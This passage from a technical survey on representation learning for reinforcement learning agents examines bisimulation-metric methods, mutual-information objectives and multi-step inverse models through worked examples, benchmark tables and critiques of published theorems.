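Suppose two codes are 0.7 apart and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. The predicted means are 0.3 apart and the standard deviations 0.4 apart, so $W_2 = 0.5$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target distance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This is less than 0.7, so the loss pulls the codes together.

In the same step, SAC updates the actor and critic, and the transition model learns to predict the next code. Errors in the critic and the transition model also update the encoder. DBC therefore trains its encoder by self-prediction as well as by distances, so it is hard to tell which of the two is responsible for a good result.

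### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots and other mechanical systems. With plain backgrounds, an agent that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. When they filled the background with drifting coloured circles, the other agents began to do worse but DBC did not. With natural videos in the background, DBC did much better than agents that used reconstruction, contrastive prediction or a version of DeepMDP. They did not compare DBC with plain SAC on these tasks.

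In a highway driving simulation with five cameras, DBC drove 179 metres on average after 100,000 training steps, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less severe.

An encoder trained on a walking task also worked for standing and running. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that the representation encodes every variable that causally affects the reward, and so generalises to any new reward that depends on the same variables. This claim is too strong, as the paddle game shows. With one move left, the states with the fruit two and three columns away are at distance zero from each other, because the agent misses the fruit in both. If a new task rewarded the agent for staying exactly two columns from the fruit, the reward would depend on the same variables as before, but the two states would have the same code. The transfer from walking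 to running is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Codes that explode or collapse

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed how the distances can go wrong during training. With exact transition probabilities, no two states can be further apart than

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10 for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9. But DBC computes its targets from a learned model, and nothing forces the model to predict codes within the range that real observations occupy. Suppose two states have equal rewards, and the model predicts next codes 1.2 times as far apart as the present ones. The target is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the current distance. If the model keeps making this error, the distance grows by 8% each time the encoder catches up with the target, and after 30 rounds it is ten times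 as large.

They observed such an explosion on a version of the cart-pole task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. To prevent this, they limit the length of every code and every predicted mean to half the maximum distance by shrinking any longer vector. On the same task, this kept the codes stable, and the agent reached the highest possible return.

The codes can also collapse. If the current policy never earns a reward, all states have the same reward now and later, so every on-policy distance is zero. An encoder that gives every state the same code then fits the targets perfectly. But the policy can't respond to differences between states if their codes are identical, so it is less likely to find the reward that would separate them again.

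Rare rewards give only a little more signal. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that, in a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, the average distance between visited states is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times their average difference in reward. If the agent earns 1 on one step in a hundred and 0 otherwise, two random steps differ in reward about 2% of the time. With a discount of 0.9, the average distance is therefore about 0.2, out of a maximum of 10.

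They proposed two remedies for collapse. One gives the agent an extra "intrinsic" reward when its transition model predicts badly, which encourages exploration and makes rewards differ between states. The other trains a network to infer the action from the codes before and after it, so the encoder has to retain whatever the action changed. In the paddle game, the second remedy would make the encoder retain the paddle's column but not the fruit's, since the fruit falls the same way whatever the agent does.

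In the cart-pole tests, the agent earned a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled even without distractions. SAC solved the task without them but failed once the observation contained enough irrelevant noise, while DBC with both the length limit and intrinsic rewards still succeeded. On a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, no method learned anything useful without intrinsic rewards, and DBC benefited from them only when it also had the length limit.

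These remedies clearly improved on DBC, but their advantage over plain SAC was smaller in tests with images. In a robot running task without distractions, the improved agent scored slightly below SAC. With videos in the background, it learned somewhat faster than SAC.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also obtained surprisingly strong results when they gave the distance between next states a weight $c$ below the discount factor. The theory offers little reason to expect this. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the difference between two states' values becomes

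$$|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s')| \le d^\pi(s,s') + \frac{2(\gamma-c)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, the last term alone is 16, although no two values can differ by more than 10. But errors in the transition model accumulate less with a lower weight. One speculation is that the critic, which still uses the full discount factor, supplies the long-term information that the distance lacks. The revised metric that Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 also starts with a weight of 0.5 and may benefit in the same way.

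### Old data and missing data

The on-policy metric compares states under the current policy, but earlier policies chose many of the actions in the replay buffer. Suppose the current policy would catch the fruit from either of two frames with one move left, so the on-policy distance between them is 0. If the buffer contains an early miss from one frame and a catch from the other, the stored rewards differ by 2. Luo and colleagues identify this mismatch as one of several gaps between the theory of behavioural metrics and the algorithms that use them.

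The on-policy metric can depend on the background even when the policy is optimal and the data are perfect. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 at the next step, with a discount of 0.9. Both are optimal, so the policy may choose the first when the background is green and the second when it is red. Two frames that differ only in colour then have different immediate rewards and are at least 0.9 apart. The original bisimulation metric avoids this problem because it always compares states under the same action.

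DBC's published implementation also departs from the theory. It replaces the sum of absolute differences between codes with a Huber distance, which squares small differences and halves the result. Before scaling, codes that differ by 0.1 in one entry are 0.005 apart, and codes that differ by 0.2 are 0.02 apart. Two steps of 0.1 therefore add up to 0.01, which is less than the direct distance of 0.02. This violates the triangle inequality, so the Huber distance is not a metric.

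In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Some states may appear in the dataset only at the end of a recorded sequence, with no action or reward following them. The metric loss then has no target for the distances between such a state and others, but the network's estimates of those distances are still used in the targets for earlier states. An agent that collects its own data can correct these estimates by visiting the state again.

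Zang, Li and colleagues addressed this problem in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). To keep the encoder from overfitting incomplete data, they replaced the squared error with an expectile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. They also rescaled the rewards to keep the codes from collapsing.

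### SimSR and RAP

SimSR, which Zang, Li and Wang introduced in 2022, gives every code a length of 1 and measures distances by angle:

$$d(z_i,z_j) = 1-\cos(z_i,z_j).$$

SimSR samples next codes from a learned transition model and needs no Wasserstein distance. Its codes cannot grow without bound, and identical codes are always at distance zero. But Luo and colleagues point out that the cosine distance never exceeds 2, while behavioural distances can be much larger. If one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another gives 0.9, they are 10 apart at a discount of 0.99, so SimSR cannot reproduce their distance without rescaling the rewards.

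RAP, a method that Chen and Pan introduced in the same year, corrects an error in the reward term. The on-policy metric compares average rewards, but DBC and MICo average the differences between sampled rewards. If a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in some state, two independent samples from that state differ by 0.5 on average, although the state's average reward is obviously the same as itself. RAP uses the identity

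$$|\bar r_i-\bar r_j| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_i-r_j)^2\bigr] - \operatorname{Var}(r_i) - \operatorname{Var}(r_j)},$$

where $\bar r_i$ and $\bar r_j$ are the average rewards. In the example, this gives $\sqrt{0.5-0.25-0.25}=0$. A separate network estimates the variances.

### Seven methods on 370 configurations

Most of these methods combine a metric loss with other losses or with normalisation. Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with plain SAC and with DeepMDP's losses to find out which component was responsible for the methods' success. They built all seven agents on SAC.

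| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Reward prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | no | no | no |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | yes |
| DBC | yes | yes | yes |
| DBC-normed (DBC with the length limit) | yes | yes | yes |
| MICo | yes | no | no |
| RAP | yes | yes | yes |
| SimSR | yes | yes | no |

The tests used 20 control tasks in which the agent receives measurements such as joint angles, and 14 in which it receives images.

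| Tasks | Variations | Configurations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 with measurements | 10 levels of random noise | 200 |
| 14 with images | 6 kinds of background | 84 |
| 6 with measurements | 5 levels of noise, mixed into every input | 30 |
| 14 with images | 4 kinds of background, with new examples at test time | 56 |

Luo and colleagues ran each method 12 times per configuration with measurements and 5 times with images, for about two million steps. Scores range from 0 to 1,000.

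SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements, and RAP on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both, while DBC consistently did worst. On a task where a simulated finger spins an object in front of a grey video, DBC scored 0 and SAC 977. The original DBC paper had included this task and reported that DBC did well with video backgrounds. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) had already reported that a simple baseline, SAC with reward and next-code prediction, outperformed DBC on image tasks with distractions.

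RAP's success is also weak evidence that metric learning helps. Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's public code, which multiply the angle between encodings by a millionth when measuring the distance between them. They note that this almost disables metric learning.

SAC and DeepMDP did almost as well with grey videos in the background, the usual distraction in this literature, as with a plain background. A good score against these videos therefore doesn't require a special method for removing noise. Two other tests were much harder. One put random noise in every background pixel, and the other used a random matrix to mix the relevant measurements with noise, so that every input contained some. All seven methods did much worse as the noise in this last test grew stronger, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

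### The effect of layer normalisation

The agents that received images already used layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a code's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1), after which the network can apply a learned scale and shift. The agents that received measurements did not use it by default. Luo and colleagues added it to all seven methods on six tasks at the strongest noise level. The table shows five of them, with the score before and after.

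| Method | finger/turn_easy | walker/run | quadruped/run | finger/turn_hard | hopper/hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 593 → 771 | 635 → 535 | 234 → 484 | 178 → 496 | 0 → 12 |
| DeepMDP | 327 → 955 | 348 → 776 | 381 → 891 | 168 → 926 | 31 → 195 |
| DBC | 202 → 194 | 24 → 343 | 220 → 291 | 98 → 96 | 0 → 6 |
| DBC-normed | 619 → 578 | 629 → 760 | 433 → 510 | 415 → 473 | 51 → 126 |
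| MICo | 419 → 745 | 456 → 611 | 418 → 467 | 207 → 335 | 0 → 2 |
| RAP | 241 → 413 | 649 → 662 | 441 → 687 | 111 → 201 | 1 → 1 |
| SimSR | 927 → 935 | 761 → 762 | 847 → 833 | 885 → 917 | 234 → 207 |

On the sixth task, balancing a pole, every method scored at least 936 with layer normalisation.

Adding layer normalisation changed DeepMDP's scores most. On finger/turn_hard, where the finger must turn an object to a small target, DeepMDP rose from 168 to 926, compared with 885 for SimSR without layer normalisation. Averaged over all six tasks, DeepMDP improved from 364 to 790, while SimSR stayed close to 775. SimSR's original lead over DeepMDP therefore seems to come largely from giving codes a fixed length. But the benefit depends on the noise, since at the weakest noise level DeepMDP already scored 846 on finger/turn_hard without layer normalisation.

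DBC adds a metric loss to DeepMDP's two auxiliary losses, yet with layer normalisation it averaged 312 on the six tasks, so the metric loss may do harm, at least in this implementation. DBC-normed averaged 570, still far behind DeepMDP. Replacing its squared metric loss with one less sensitive to large errors, and using a slowly updated target encoder, helped only modestly.

Luo and colleagues also removed self-prediction from a simplified version of SimSR, and performance dropped sharply. SimSR, which had the best scores on measurements, therefore depends heavily on a loss that needs no behavioural distance. The metric loss also takes time to compute. On images, DBC's updates took about twice as long as SAC's, while DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long as SAC's.

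### Measuring how much noise an encoder removes

Returns show how well an agent acts, but not whether its encoder ignores distractions. Earlier papers often judged this by plotting codes in two dimensions and checking whether similar states appeared close together. Luo and colleagues introduced a numerical measure instead, the denoising factor:

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}.$$

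Pos is the average distance between the codes of two observations with the same relevant state but different noise. Neg is the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn independently from those the agent encounters. If changing only the background of the paddle game moves the code by 0.2 on average, and the codes of two random frames are 0.8 apart on average, the denoising factor is 0.6. An encoder that removes all noise scores 1, and one that responds only to noise scores about 0.

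An encoder can have a high denoising factor and still discard information the agent needs. For example, an encoder that records only the paddle's column gives the same code to frames that differ only in background, so Pos is 0 and the factor is 1, but the agent can't see the fruit. The factor is therefore useful only alongside the return.

It also depends on which states the agent visits, so comparing agents with different policies can be misleading. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues collected data with a SAC agent that used layer normalisation, and trained a second encoder on the same data using only the metric loss. This encoder did not affect the agent's actions. Where a method needed a transition model, they trained one on the second encoder's codes but stopped its gradients from changing the encoder.

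Encoders trained only on a metric loss removed some noise, but generally less than an encoder trained only on self-prediction. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference. Layer normalisation greatly improved denoising by self-prediction but only modestly improved the metric methods. When Luo and colleagues trained the second encoder on both a metric loss and self-prediction, it generally removed no more noise than with self-prediction alone.

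MICo's denoising factor was relatively low, as one would expect of a distance that can place a state some way from itself.

### What could still favour metrics

All these experiments used SAC on continuous control tasks, mainly simulated robot locomotion. Luo and colleagues leave discrete actions, other kinds of bodies and other base algorithms to future work. They also left out the intrinsic rewards and action prediction that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had added to DBC, so the results don't test those remedies for sparse rewards. Not every method ran with its original settings. MICo's own code uses networks four times as wide and multiplies rewards by 0.1, which changes the size of the distances the encoder has to match.

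The 2025 results for revised MICo and SimSR, which used DrQ-v2 as the base algorithm, are more favourable. They are good evidence that the choice of metric matters, but beating DrQ-v2 doesn't show that a metric adds anything to self-prediction. Testing that would require adding self-prediction and the same normalisation to DrQ-v2, then comparing results with and without the metric loss.

Metrics may have a clearer role when rewards are sparse. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed reward in the distance with a random draw from a predicted Gaussian distribution. It keeps the standard deviation $\sigma$ above a minimum, so two draws differ even if the agent has never earned a reward. For two states with the same predicted mean and standard deviation, the average absolute difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about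 $1.13\sigma$.

This prevents all the target distances from falling to zero, but the added difference is the same for two frames that differ only in their background, so it keeps codes apart without showing which differences matter. The predictor may be more informative, because Liang and colleagues train it on the discounted sum of rewards over several steps. This distinguishes states shortly before a reward from states far from one, even though both have an immediate reward of zero.

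The agent also uses the metric to explore, receiving a bonus for moving further from the average of a batch of past experience. Liang and colleagues report that the agent outperformed recent methods on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on a set of mazes. Since the bonus changes which states the agent visits, a higher score could reflect better exploration rather than a better representation.

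## Which mutual-information objectives keep what control needs?

Behavioural distances give an encoder no training signal until rewards differ. Mutual information can provide one before then, because an agent can measure how well its codes and actions predict one another in any record of its experience. Rakelly and colleagues examined three such objectives and asked whether an encoder that maximises them always preserves the optimal action values.

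### Three objectives

Let $Z_t$ be the code at step $t$ and $A_t$ the action.

- Forward information, $I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t,A_t)$, measures how much the present code and action reveal about the next code.
- State-only transition information, $I(Z_{t+k};\,Z_t)$, measures how much the present code reveals about a later one when the action is unknown.
- Inverse information, $I(A_t;\,Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$, measures how much a later code reveals about the action, given the present code.

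Forward information equals $H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t,A_t)$. The second term is small when the next code is predictable from the current code and action, which is also the aim of self-prediction. The first term is large only when codes vary. A constant encoder therefore has zero forward information, even though it is perfect at self-prediction.

Rakelly and colleagues match each objective to existing methods. Deep reinforcement and infomax learning, which Mazoure and colleagues introduced in 2020, is close to forward information. Contrastive predictive coding, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts later codes from earlier ones without using the action, so it approximates state-only information. Inverse models, such as the one Pathak and colleagues used in 2017 to encourage exploration, predict the action from the codes before and after it.

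An agent can train an inverse model as an ordinary classifier. For the other two objectives, Rakelly and colleagues used a contrastive loss. A network receives the current code $z$ and several candidates for the next code, and learns to pick the real one from among others taken from unrelated transitions. It scores each candidate $z'$ by $\exp(z^\top W z')$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. For forward information, the network also receives the action, appended to $z$.

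### Why forward information is sufficient

Rakelly and colleagues assume that the data cover every state and action, that training finds the true maximum, and that rewards depend only on the state. For an encoder that gives each state $S$ a single code, the proof reduces to four steps.

1. An encoder can discard information but not create it, so forward information can't exceed $I(S_{t+1};S_t,A_t)$, the amount for the full states. An encoder that keeps the whole state reaches this limit, so every encoder that maximises the objective must reach it too.
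2. The limit splits into two parts:
$$I(S_{t+1};S_t,A_t) = I(S_{t+1};Z_t,A_t) + I(S_{t+1};S_t\mid Z_t,A_t).$$
At the maximum, the first part already equals the whole, so the second is zero. Once the code and action are known, the full state says nothing more about the next state.
3. Two states with the same code must therefore have the same distribution of next states under every action.
4. All later rewards depend on the next state and what follows it, so the two states have the same optimal action values under every reward function.

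The last step counts rewards from the next state onwards. It can fail if the reward also depends on the action, as Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a light turns red or green at random before each move, and the agent earns a bonus for pressing the matching button. The light doesn't help predict the next frame, so the encoder may drop it, and the agent must then guess.

### How the other two objectives fail

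The counterexample for state-only information has four states, two actions and a reward for reaching $s_2$. The following transitions fit its description.

| State | $a_0$ leads to | $a_1$ leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_3$ | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ or $s_2$ | $s_0$ | $s_3$ |

If the agent acts at random, all four states are equally common. The next state then has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the present state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the state-only information is 1 bit. Merging $s_0$ and $s_3$ lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits and the remaining uncertainty to 0.5 bits. The state-only information is still 1 bit, so maximizing it gives no reason to keep the two states separate. Maximizing forward information does, because the merger lowers it from 2 bits to 1.

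The merger matters because the agent should choose $a_1$ in $s_0$ but $a_0$ in $s_3$. The policy Rakelly and colleagues computed from the merged states earned 0.5, while the optimum is 1.0. With the transitions above, the merged code could express a good policy, which is to always return to $s_0$ and then choose $a_1$. But planning with merged states averages over $s_0$ and $s_3$, so both actions appear to reach $s_2$ half the time and the agent has no reason to prefer returning to $s_0$.

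Inverse information fails on a different problem. Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and makes one move.

| State | $a_0$ leads to | $a_1$ leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_0$ | $s_2$, reward 1 | $s_3$, reward 0 |
| $s_1$ | $s_4$, reward 0 | $s_5$, reward 1 |

Every next state identifies the action, even if $s_0$ and $s_1$ share a code. The inverse information is therefore 1 bit, the most that two equally likely actions allow. But the best actions in $s_0$ and $s_1$ are opposite, so whichever action the agent takes for the shared code earns 0.5 on average instead of 1.

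Requiring the code to predict the present reward as well doesn't help, because $s_0$ and $s_1$ have the same present reward. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) describes training a world model on reward prediction and inverse information together, but those two terms alone can't guarantee a sufficient code. Predicting the next code would reveal that $s_0$ and $s_1$ share a code, because taking $a_0$ from that code leads sometimes to $s_2$ and sometimes to $s_4$.

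### Tests on the paddle game

Rakelly and colleagues then tested whether these failures occur in practice. They collected 50,000 transitions from *catcher* with a random policy, trained an encoder with each objective and froze the encoders. A soft actor-critic agent then learned to play from the frozen codes, with five runs per experiment. They also trained a decoder to recover the position of each object from the codes.

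With inverse information, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. The decoder located the fruit poorly, as expected, since the agent doesn't control it. Collecting the data with an optimal policy did not fix this.

The test of state-only information replaced the paddle with a gripper that has to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so under a random policy its present position doesn't help predict its next one. The decoder predicted whether the gripper was open no better than chance. The agent could still move under the fruit, but it opened and closed the gripper at random. Forward information produced useful codes in both games, and the resulting agents did at least as well as agents that learned their encoder from reward alone.

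The gaps widened when ten new coloured circles appeared in the background at every step. Inverse information now failed in both games, state-only information still failed with the gripper, and learning from reward alone did poorly in both. Results on *catcher* were similar when the circles bounced around the screen instead of being redrawn at every step, so forward information can cope with at least some predictable distractions.

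Prediction error may be an unreliable way to judge an encoder. Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict nearly optimal action values from the frozen codes. The average errors were about the same for sufficient and insufficient codes, but the insufficient codes produced worse policies. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states can change behaviour a lot.

### The price of predicting everything

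An encoder can increase forward information by encoding anything predictable. Suppose the paddle game's background cycles through its 1,024 scenes in a fixed order. The present scene then determines the next one, so encoding it adds $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of forward information, although no decision depends on it. The relevant state adds at most 6 bits. If the game draws a new scene at random every step, encoding the scene adds nothing. If the scene stays the same with probability 0.9 and is otherwise redrawn at random, encoding it adds about 8.5 bits.

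Encoding the background doesn't increase inverse information in any of these cases. But state-only information has the same weakness as forward information, because the background changes regardless of what the agent does.

An encoder that maximises forward information also separates relevant states that an agent could safely merge. The strictest condition for merging states reduced the 64 relevant states to 50 codes, but this encoder needs a separate code for each of the 64. If the paddle stays still, each state leads to a different next state or comes from a different previous one, and both kinds of difference affect forward information.

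Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that a representation cannot suffice for every policy if it contains less information than the smallest one that maximises forward information. A three-state problem contradicts this, at least for optimal action values. From a hub, *left* leads to room A and *right* to room B, and every action in either room leads back to the hub. Under a random policy, merging the rooms lowers forward information from 1.5 bits to 1, because the representation no longer shows which way the agent went. But the rooms have identical futures, so their optimal action values are the same under every reward function, provided rewards are counted from the next state onwards, as in the proof.

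### Why large mutual information is hard to estimate

A contrastive estimate of mutual information equals $\log_2 N$ minus the average loss in bits, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Since the loss can't be negative, an estimate made with 512 candidates can't exceed 9 bits, however much information the codes share.

This limit also affects what the encoder learns. With the cycling background and 512 candidates, an encoder that records nothing has a loss of 9 bits. Recording only the fruit's column would lower the loss by about 2 bits. But an encoder that records the background can rule out nearly all the false candidates, because each has only a 1/1,024 chance of having the right scene. Its loss is about 0.45 bits, and adding the fruit's column lowers this by only 0.33 bits. Once the encoder has learned the background, training therefore does little to make it learn the fruit too. Rakelly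 and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an encoder of limited capacity might record a complex moving background instead of the fruit.

Other estimators can avoid the $\log_2 N$ limit set by the number of candidates, but the number of samples still limits them. Suppose $X$ takes one of $M$ equally likely values and $Y$ always equals $X$, so their mutual information is $\log_2 M$ bits. If an agent draws $n$ samples and $M = n^2$, there is about a 61% chance that no value appears twice. The samples then look like samples from a variable with far more values. A method that makes no assumptions about the distribution and rarely overstates the information therefore can't give an estimate much above $2\log_2 n$ bits. With 50,000 samples, this is about 31 bits. Demonstrating 100 bits would take around $2^{50}$ samples, or a million billion. McAllester and Stratos proved more generally that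 the most information an estimator can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

The *catcher* experiments show that an agent can learn a useful code without an accurate estimate of mutual information. The code may contain a lot of information even when the estimate is low, and a high estimate may come entirely from information about the background.

### Predicting actions over several steps

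Inverse information ignores the background however predictable it is, so researchers have tried to keep this advantage while recovering more of what the agent controls. A model that looks only one step ahead can lose even the controllable information. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six states in a ring, where one action moves forward and the other moves back. Suppose opposite states share a code, so that 1 and 4 look the same, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Each pair of successive codes still identifies the action, so a one-step inverse model makes no errors.

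If the agent can also stay put, looking two steps ahead reveals that the encoder has merged states 2 and 5. From state 1, the agent can reach state 2 in two steps whether it first moves forward or stays put, but it can reach state 5 in two steps only if it first moves back. Merging the two states therefore makes the first action harder to predict.

Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, predicts whole sequences of actions, which they call paths. At each time step it does the following.

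1. It extends every stored path by each possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of the extended paths at random, follows it and records the final observation.
3. It trains a classifier to predict from this observation which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier can't tell two paths apart, they lead to the same relevant state, so the algorithm drops one of them.

The classifier has no use for exogenous noise. For an observation with relevant state $s$ and noise $\xi$, the probability of path $v$ is

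$$P(v\mid o) = \frac{p(s\mid v)}{\sum_{v'} p(s\mid v')}.$$

The probability of $\xi$ is the same for every path, so it cancels. This holds only because the agent fixes its actions in advance. If the agent turned left whenever it saw a duck, the ducks would help predict the path.

With $S$ relevant states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, PPE needs on the order of $S^2A^2H$ episodes, times a logarithmic factor. Episodes must almost always start in the same relevant state. Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock", where the agent has ten actions at each step and a wrong one forfeits the main reward. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps. A contrastive method, a one-step inverse model and a bisimulation method failed to solve even a five-step lock within 500,000 episodes.

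Lamb and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need to restart from the same state. Their algorithm, AC-State, predicts the first action between two observations $k$ steps apart, with the loss

$$-\log P\bigl(a_t \mid \phi(o_t),\,\phi(o_{t+k});\,k\bigr),$$

averaged over $k$ from 1 to some maximum $K$. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, it looks for the one with the fewest codes. In practice, it approximates this search with a penalty on information and a fixed list of possible codes.

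The best predictor depends only on the relevant state, so an encoder never needs to record the noise. Any two relevant states also lead to different predictions from some starting point, so an encoder can't merge them without increasing the loss. This argument requires a finite number of relevant states, deterministic transitions between them, and data from a policy that ignores the noise but visits everything. The agent must also be able to get from any relevant state to any other within $D$ steps.

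One test of AC-State used a real robot arm that moved between nine positions while a television, flashing lights and people changed the background. The arm moved at random for six hours, which produced about 14,000 samples.

| Training objective | Accuracy in identifying the arm's position |
| --- | --- |
| AC-State | 99.8% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% |
| Contrastive | 33.1% |
| Autoencoder | 20.8% |

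The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory had predicted.

None of this recovers the fruit in the paddle game. The agent can't move the fruit from one column to another, so the requirement that the agent can reach every relevant state excludes the fruit from $s$. AC-State would treat the fruit as noise, and Lamb and colleagues claim that their code is sufficient only when the reward does not depend on the noise. Efroni and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the noise by using PPE only to explore. A second algorithm then learns the policy from the full observations, which still include the fruit.

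### Where looking further ahead fails

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the guarantee for AC-State. The first concerns how many steps ahead the model must cover. It can separate two states only if the agent can reach both from the same starting point in exactly the same number of steps. Lamb and colleagues assumed that $D$ steps would always be enough.

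Levine and colleagues give an example with four states and $D=3$. The agent has a choice only in state $a$, where one action begins a loop of three moves and the other a loop of two. Starting from $a$, it can reach $b$ or $d$ in one step, $a$ or $c$ in two, and $a$, $b$ or $d$ in three. Only at the fourth step are $c$ and $d$ both possible, so a model that looks three steps ahead can merge them without any loss. Whenever a suitable number of steps exists, $2D^2+D$ steps are enough, which is 21 for $D=3$ and 210 for $D=10$. In the worst cases, the requirement grows with the square of $D$.

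The second error is that sometimes no number of steps is enough. Suppose *left* takes the agent from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$, while *right* takes it from $a$ to $d$ to $e$ and back to $a$. The agent is in $b$ or $d$ after one step, and in $c$ or $e$ after two. Since the model is given the number of steps, it can recognise the action from a code that merges $b$ with $c$ and $d$ with $e$. But the agent can't plan with this code, because the code for $b$ and $c$ sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to $a$.

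Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a loss for predicting the next code from the present code and action, much as in self-prediction. They prove that an encoder that minimises both losses recovers a correct controllable state, provided the model's horizon is long enough. On an image-based maze with periodic movement, the combined method, ACDF, produced an encoder good enough for planning in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. Both methods succeeded in all 20 runs on an ordinary maze. Levine and colleagues call the failures "edge cases", because a single state in which the agent can stay put is enough for AC-State to work with $K=D$.

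The six-state ring without the option to stay is one of these cases, and there the forward loss doesn't help either. Every move switches the agent between odd and even states, and each pair of opposite states has one of each, so the starting state and the number of steps always reveal which one the agent has reached. Moving forward from either also leads to the same next code, so the merged ring is perfectly predictable. Under the definition that Levine and colleagues use, this merger is correct, because the switch between odd and even happens whatever the agent does. But if only state 1 gives a reward, the agent should move back from state 2 and forward from state 5, even though these two states share a code.

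### Recent attempts to keep only what control needs

One-step inverse models are still in use. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) combines one with self-prediction and lets gradients flow through both sides of the prediction. The action loss prevents collapse, because with a constant encoder the inverse model could do no better than predict the average action. In a test with a single movable dot, the encoder used practically only two of its 64 available dimensions, and these matched the dot's position. When a second dot moved randomly on its own, the encoder left it out.

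Ivashkov and colleagues count this filtering as a success and report competitive planning performance on simple control tasks. But the falling fruit in *catcher* also moves on its own, so the same encoder would probably filter it out and fail at the task. Ivashkov and colleagues also note that the earlier theorems on multi-step inverse models don't cover their method, which is one-step and uses continuous states and actions.

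Other researchers define the code by the decisions it must support. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent facing a hidden condition $C$ that stays fixed for an episode, such as the weight of a robot's load. A code $Z$ computed from recent experience $O$ is "observation sufficient" if it keeps everything the experience reveals about the condition, so that $I(C;Z) = I(C;O)$. It is "control sufficient" if some policy that uses it earns as much reward as an agent that knows $C$. If the paddle game had eight equally likely winds, four in each direction, and only the direction affected the best moves, identifying the wind would take 3 bits, while acting well would take 1.

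Discarding $\varepsilon$ bits about $C$ need not raise the rate of errors in identifying it, contrary to another claim by Gu and colleagues. Suppose $C$ has two equally likely values, and the best guess from the experience is right with probability 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The agent can also tell from the experience which probability applies. Dropping the information about which probability applies loses about 0.09 bits about $C$, but the best guess stays the same and is still wrong 25% of the time. The number of bits lost is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes, even when all of those bits concern the hidden condition.

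Preserving a state's value can also leave out what the agent needs to act. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) considers agents that receive a goal $G$ and encode it as $Z$. The code is "action sufficient" if $I(A;G\mid S,Z)=0$, meaning that once the state and code are known, the full goal adds no information about the right action. In a corridor, a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right are equally valuable but require opposite actions, so a code that records only the value loses 1 bit about the action. This is consistent with the earlier result that preserving optimal action values preserves the best action, because this code keeps only the best action's value, not which action achieves it.

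*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) instead examines whether a code is enough to calculate values step by step. The agent must also be able to update the code from its latest interaction. Such a code doesn't have to preserve the agent's full beliefs about what is hidden. A code that keeps all the information about one hidden variable may still not determine what happens next.

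## How few bits does an agent need to act well?

A representation that is sufficient for control can still carry far more information than the agent uses, and an agent with an insufficient one can lose almost no reward. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep that loss within a chosen limit.

### The rate-distortion function

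Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the rate-distortion function for a source $X$, a code $Z$ and a distortion $d(x,z)$, the loss from using $z$ in place of $x$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(z\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,z)]\le D} I(X;Z).$$

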